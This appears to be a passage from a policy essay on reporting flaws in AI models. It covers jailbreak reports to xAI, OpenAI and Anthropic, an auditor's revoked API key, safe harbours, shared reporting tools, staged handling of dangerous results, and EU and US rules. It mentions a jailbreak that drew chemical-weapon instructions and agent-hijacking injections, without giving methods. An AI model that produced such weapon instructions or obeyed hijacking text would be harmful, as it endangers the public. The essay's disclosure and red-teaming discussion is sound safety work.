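Agarwal invited Moonshot to respond to the Kimi K3 audit on 6 August 2026 and published the audit four days later, before receiving a reply, with a promise to add it word for word. Four days is very short by the standards of computer security. The usual reason for waiting is weaker here, since the weights were already public and the audit contained no recipe for an attack. But a longer wait would have done users little harm, and Moonshot might have explained the empty replies from its service.

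Sometimes no one at the company replies to a report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a report of a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request. The report included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated response. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may be one reason companies don't reply, because a written record of a known risk could later help somebody prove negligence. They offer no direct evidence that this happened at SpaceXAI, and a shortage of staff to answer reports would have had the same result.

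Companies that invite reports often restrict what the researcher can say afterwards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons only from people who had been admitted to a programme and had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even problems it had already fixed. Its newer programme for cyberattack jailbreaks, however, lets anyone submit a report without signing such an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

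In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems, such as hidden instructions that hijack an agent at least half the time. The bounty excluded ordinary jailbreaks, although the company occasionally runs private contests on biological risks.

An auditor who downloads a model can avoid most of these agreements, but the model still comes with a licence, which can contain unexpected terms. Longpre and colleagues (2024) point out that Llama 2's licence ended a user's rights if the user relied on the model's outputs in an intellectual property lawsuit.

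### The auditor who lost an API key

Auditors of open-weight models often need closed models to grade answers or for comparison, and Agarwal used OpenAI's models for both. On 6 August, Agarwal sent them biology questions from the WMDP quiz, along with answers to grade. Two days later, Agarwal used them to grade answers from another test. OpenAI revoked Agarwal's API key for "prohibitive biological use" within about an hour and a half of the last successful request.

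Agarwal checked every log made with the old key and found no answer that the flag had blocked or cut short, so the revocation did not damage the results already collected. It could easily have damaged a longer project, because a group that loses its judge model halfway through has to grade the remaining transcripts with a different one, and the two sets of grades may not be comparable.

Only Agarwal's account is public, and it does not show whether a person at OpenAI reviewed the case. The company has good reason to watch for people who send many questions about dangerous biology, and an auditor running a published quiz may look to the company much like somebody trying to learn how to make a weapon. A volunteer group can reduce the risk by asking for permission in advance, grading multiple-choice answers with an ordinary program, and using an open-weight judge for the rest. It should also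 test a backup judge on the same hand-labelled transcripts before it needs one.

### Safe harbours

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two commitments to remedy such cases. They knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest work, and they argued that fear of losing an account or being sued discouraged others.

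Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue anyone who does research in good faith and follows its disclosure rules. It agrees to treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. It also gives up claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts bypassing technical locks, and waives any terms of use that forbid the research.

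The second, a technical safe harbour, protects the researcher's account. The company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, explains how to appeal, and restores accounts it wrongly suspended. Agarwal's case shows why the legal promise is not enough, because OpenAI could stop the work without suing anyone.

Researchers would also have to limit their testing to the systems covered, report problems promptly, avoid harming users or reading their private data, and keep details confidential for the agreed period.

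Longpre and colleagues propose that protection should depend on what a person did, which somebody can examine afterwards, so a criminal could not qualify just by claiming to be a researcher. They insist that the company should not be the only judge of good faith, and suggest that universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance. Advance approval would help companies tell researchers from attackers, but it would favour people with institutional connections over the unaffiliated volunteers who most need protection.

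OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal. Yet Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if a third party sues over authorised work, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*.

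Adoption is voluntary, and a company can waive only its own claims, so it can't promise that prosecutors won't bring charges. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the hacking law, but HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that this does not necessarily cover all AI research. For example, a test for dishonesty or political bias may have nothing to do with computer security.

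### One report for everyone affected

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argued that AI needed its own form of coordinated disclosure, covering more than security flaws. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and 33 co-authors, 2025) developed the idea. According to Johnson, policy director of the Knight Institute, it called for legal protection for researchers, guidance on outside evaluation, and shared infrastructure to send each report to every company affected. It also urged governments, when buying AI, to favour systems that outsiders can evaluate.

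Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, examined 12 existing reporting systems. Only three accepted anonymous reports, eight coordinated with other organisations, and nine allowed public disclosure. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Four of the systems belonged to Anthropic, Google or OpenAI and covered only that company's products. None of the 12 belonged to Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Moonshot or Z.ai. The survey covered only prominent systems, so these companies may have a reporting inbox that it didn't include. But someone who finds a flaw in one of their models will probably have to start with a coordinator or a public database.

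The researchers also built a reporting tool, FLARE-AI, with advice from 49 experts. A user answers at least six questions, and the tool produces a standard report and suggests who should receive it. This could save a lot of work, because sending the same finding to a dozen organisations can take a day or more of filling in forms. But Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that when the tool launched in July, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

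CERT/CC is one of the planned destinations for audit reports. Its staff can look for other products built on the same model, contact their makers and issue a CVE number, the standard label for a known security flaw (Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*). This would suit open-weight models particularly well, because the original developer often doesn't know who is using them. The report should give the checksum of the weights and list any derivatives the auditors have tested, so that recipients can tell whether their copy is affected.

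A separate draft, The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), describes a confidential exchange for security incidents and near misses, inspired by NASA's reporting system for aviation. The exchange would cover both open and closed models. Confidentiality might encourage companies to admit mistakes, but volunteers would learn only what the exchange published.

### When the evidence is dangerous

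The strongest proof that a model can help make a weapon is a correct set of instructions, but publishing them would help anyone who wanted to make the weapon, even without the model. Publishing the test questions can also do harm, because a detailed question may reveal which step is difficult. It may also spoil the test, since developers can then train their models on the answers.

A jailbreak prompt for an open-weight model adds little danger if people can already download a copy with the refusals removed. But the same prompt may work on closed models, whose developers can still block it. Auditors should therefore try it on the main closed models, where the rules allow, and warn those developers before publishing.

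Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that confidentiality agreements should cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. With open weights there may never be a complete fix, so auditors and developers should agree on a date. A volunteer group could handle a dangerous result in stages:

1. The finder seals the full transcript and publishes only its checksum, which will later prove that nobody has edited the file.
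2. Two vetted specialists replay the result and judge whether the answer is correct and adds anything to what a search engine would provide.
3. The group tells the developer, a coordinator such as CERT/CC and a government institute, and agrees on a publication date.
4. On that date it publishes the model version, the general subject, the number of runs, the success rate and the reviewers' conclusion. The prompts and answers stay sealed.

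The public then has to trust the specialists. Two reviewers may share a blind spot, and whoever chooses them can exclude inconvenient critics. It would help to publish the reviewers' names, funding and any disagreement between them, and to let the developer nominate only one reviewer. The group should seal only the dangerous parts, because embarrassing results can easily be labelled hazardous.

Sexual images of children need stricter rules because possessing them is a crime in many countries, whatever the reason. An auditor who generates one as evidence may have broken the law. Only one of the 12 reporting systems in the FLARE-AI survey gave any guidance on this. FLARE-AI includes a question about such material in its first step and directs people to the authorities instead of accepting files. Volunteers should not test for such material without legal advice.

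### Delangue, Papadatos and the speed of defence

How much an auditor should publish depends partly on whether attackers or defenders will use the information faster. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders. In July, Hugging Face used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 to defend itself against a break-in by OpenAI's agents. The Next Web reports Delangue as saying that systems able to stop one attack could stop millions more. He also says that withholding models would not solve the problem, since the recent incidents involved unreleased models (Benzinga's *Hugging Face CEO Calls for Mandatory Disclosure of AI Cyberattacks* (2026)). He wants companies to be required to disclose attacks carried out by AI.

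Henry Papadatos, of the safety non-profit SaferAI, calls the claim about defence overstated and says that developers should not release dangerous capabilities openly. He argues that a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. SaferAI had tested GLM-5.2 and found that it was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, yet refused none of the dangerous ones. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

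Each has evidence for part of the argument. Hugging Face's experience shows that a capable defender can benefit from an open model, and one that doesn't refuse may be especially useful to somebody analysing an attack. But Hugging Face employs people who run AI models for a living, and most hospitals do not. The incidents with unreleased models show that secrecy does not make a model safe, but not that releasing it adds no danger. Delangue also runs a business that depends on open models, which is a reason to look for evidence from other defenders.

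Better evidence would measure how long attackers and defenders each take to act on a finding. If attackers can use a new capability within a week but hospitals need three months to install a defence, publication leaves the hospitals exposed for about twelve weeks. Auditors can shorten that period by warning defenders before they publish details, and by including something a small organisation can use, such as a detection rule or a list of settings to change. They can't eliminate it for organisations that have nobody to apply the advice.

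### Who has to respond

The European Union's AI Act places the clearest legal duties on open-weight developers, including foreign ones that offer their models in the EU. As adopted in 2024, it requires all providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. It exempts providers of models under free and open-source licences from some other paperwork, unless the models pose "systemic risk". Tse and colleagues note that providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

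The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

With 104 billion active parameters, Kimi K3 would pass the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens. A 27-billion-parameter model would need about 62 trillion. The strictest duties therefore probably apply to the largest open-weight models but not to many of those that volunteers can run at home, unless the European Commission designates them for another reason.

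Most people who modify a model also don't have these duties. A modifier becomes a provider only after changing the model significantly, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a rough threshold for this, which is using a third of the original training compute for the modification. Someone who spends a few hundred dollars removing refusals uses far less compute than that.

The accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show they comply. Its safety chapter comes close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted. Companies that sign it agree to give independent evaluators free access to models with systemic risk, and releasing the weights can count as access. They also promise not to sue evaluators who follow the rules, and not to delay publication more than 30 business days except in unusual cases.

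The United States relies mainly on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. However, the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

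Every signatory except Anthropic has published some open weights, so the accord covers part of the field. It leaves out Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Mistral, and American developers such as Ai2 and Thinking Machines. A separate government review of advanced models before release will apply only to closed ones, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), which cites Axios. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, says China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse.

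A volunteer who finds a flaw in a small open-weight model, or in somebody's modified copy, will therefore often be writing to people who have no legal duty to reply. It makes sense to send the report to the developer, the main hosts and a coordinator at the same time, and to state in it when the findings will become public.
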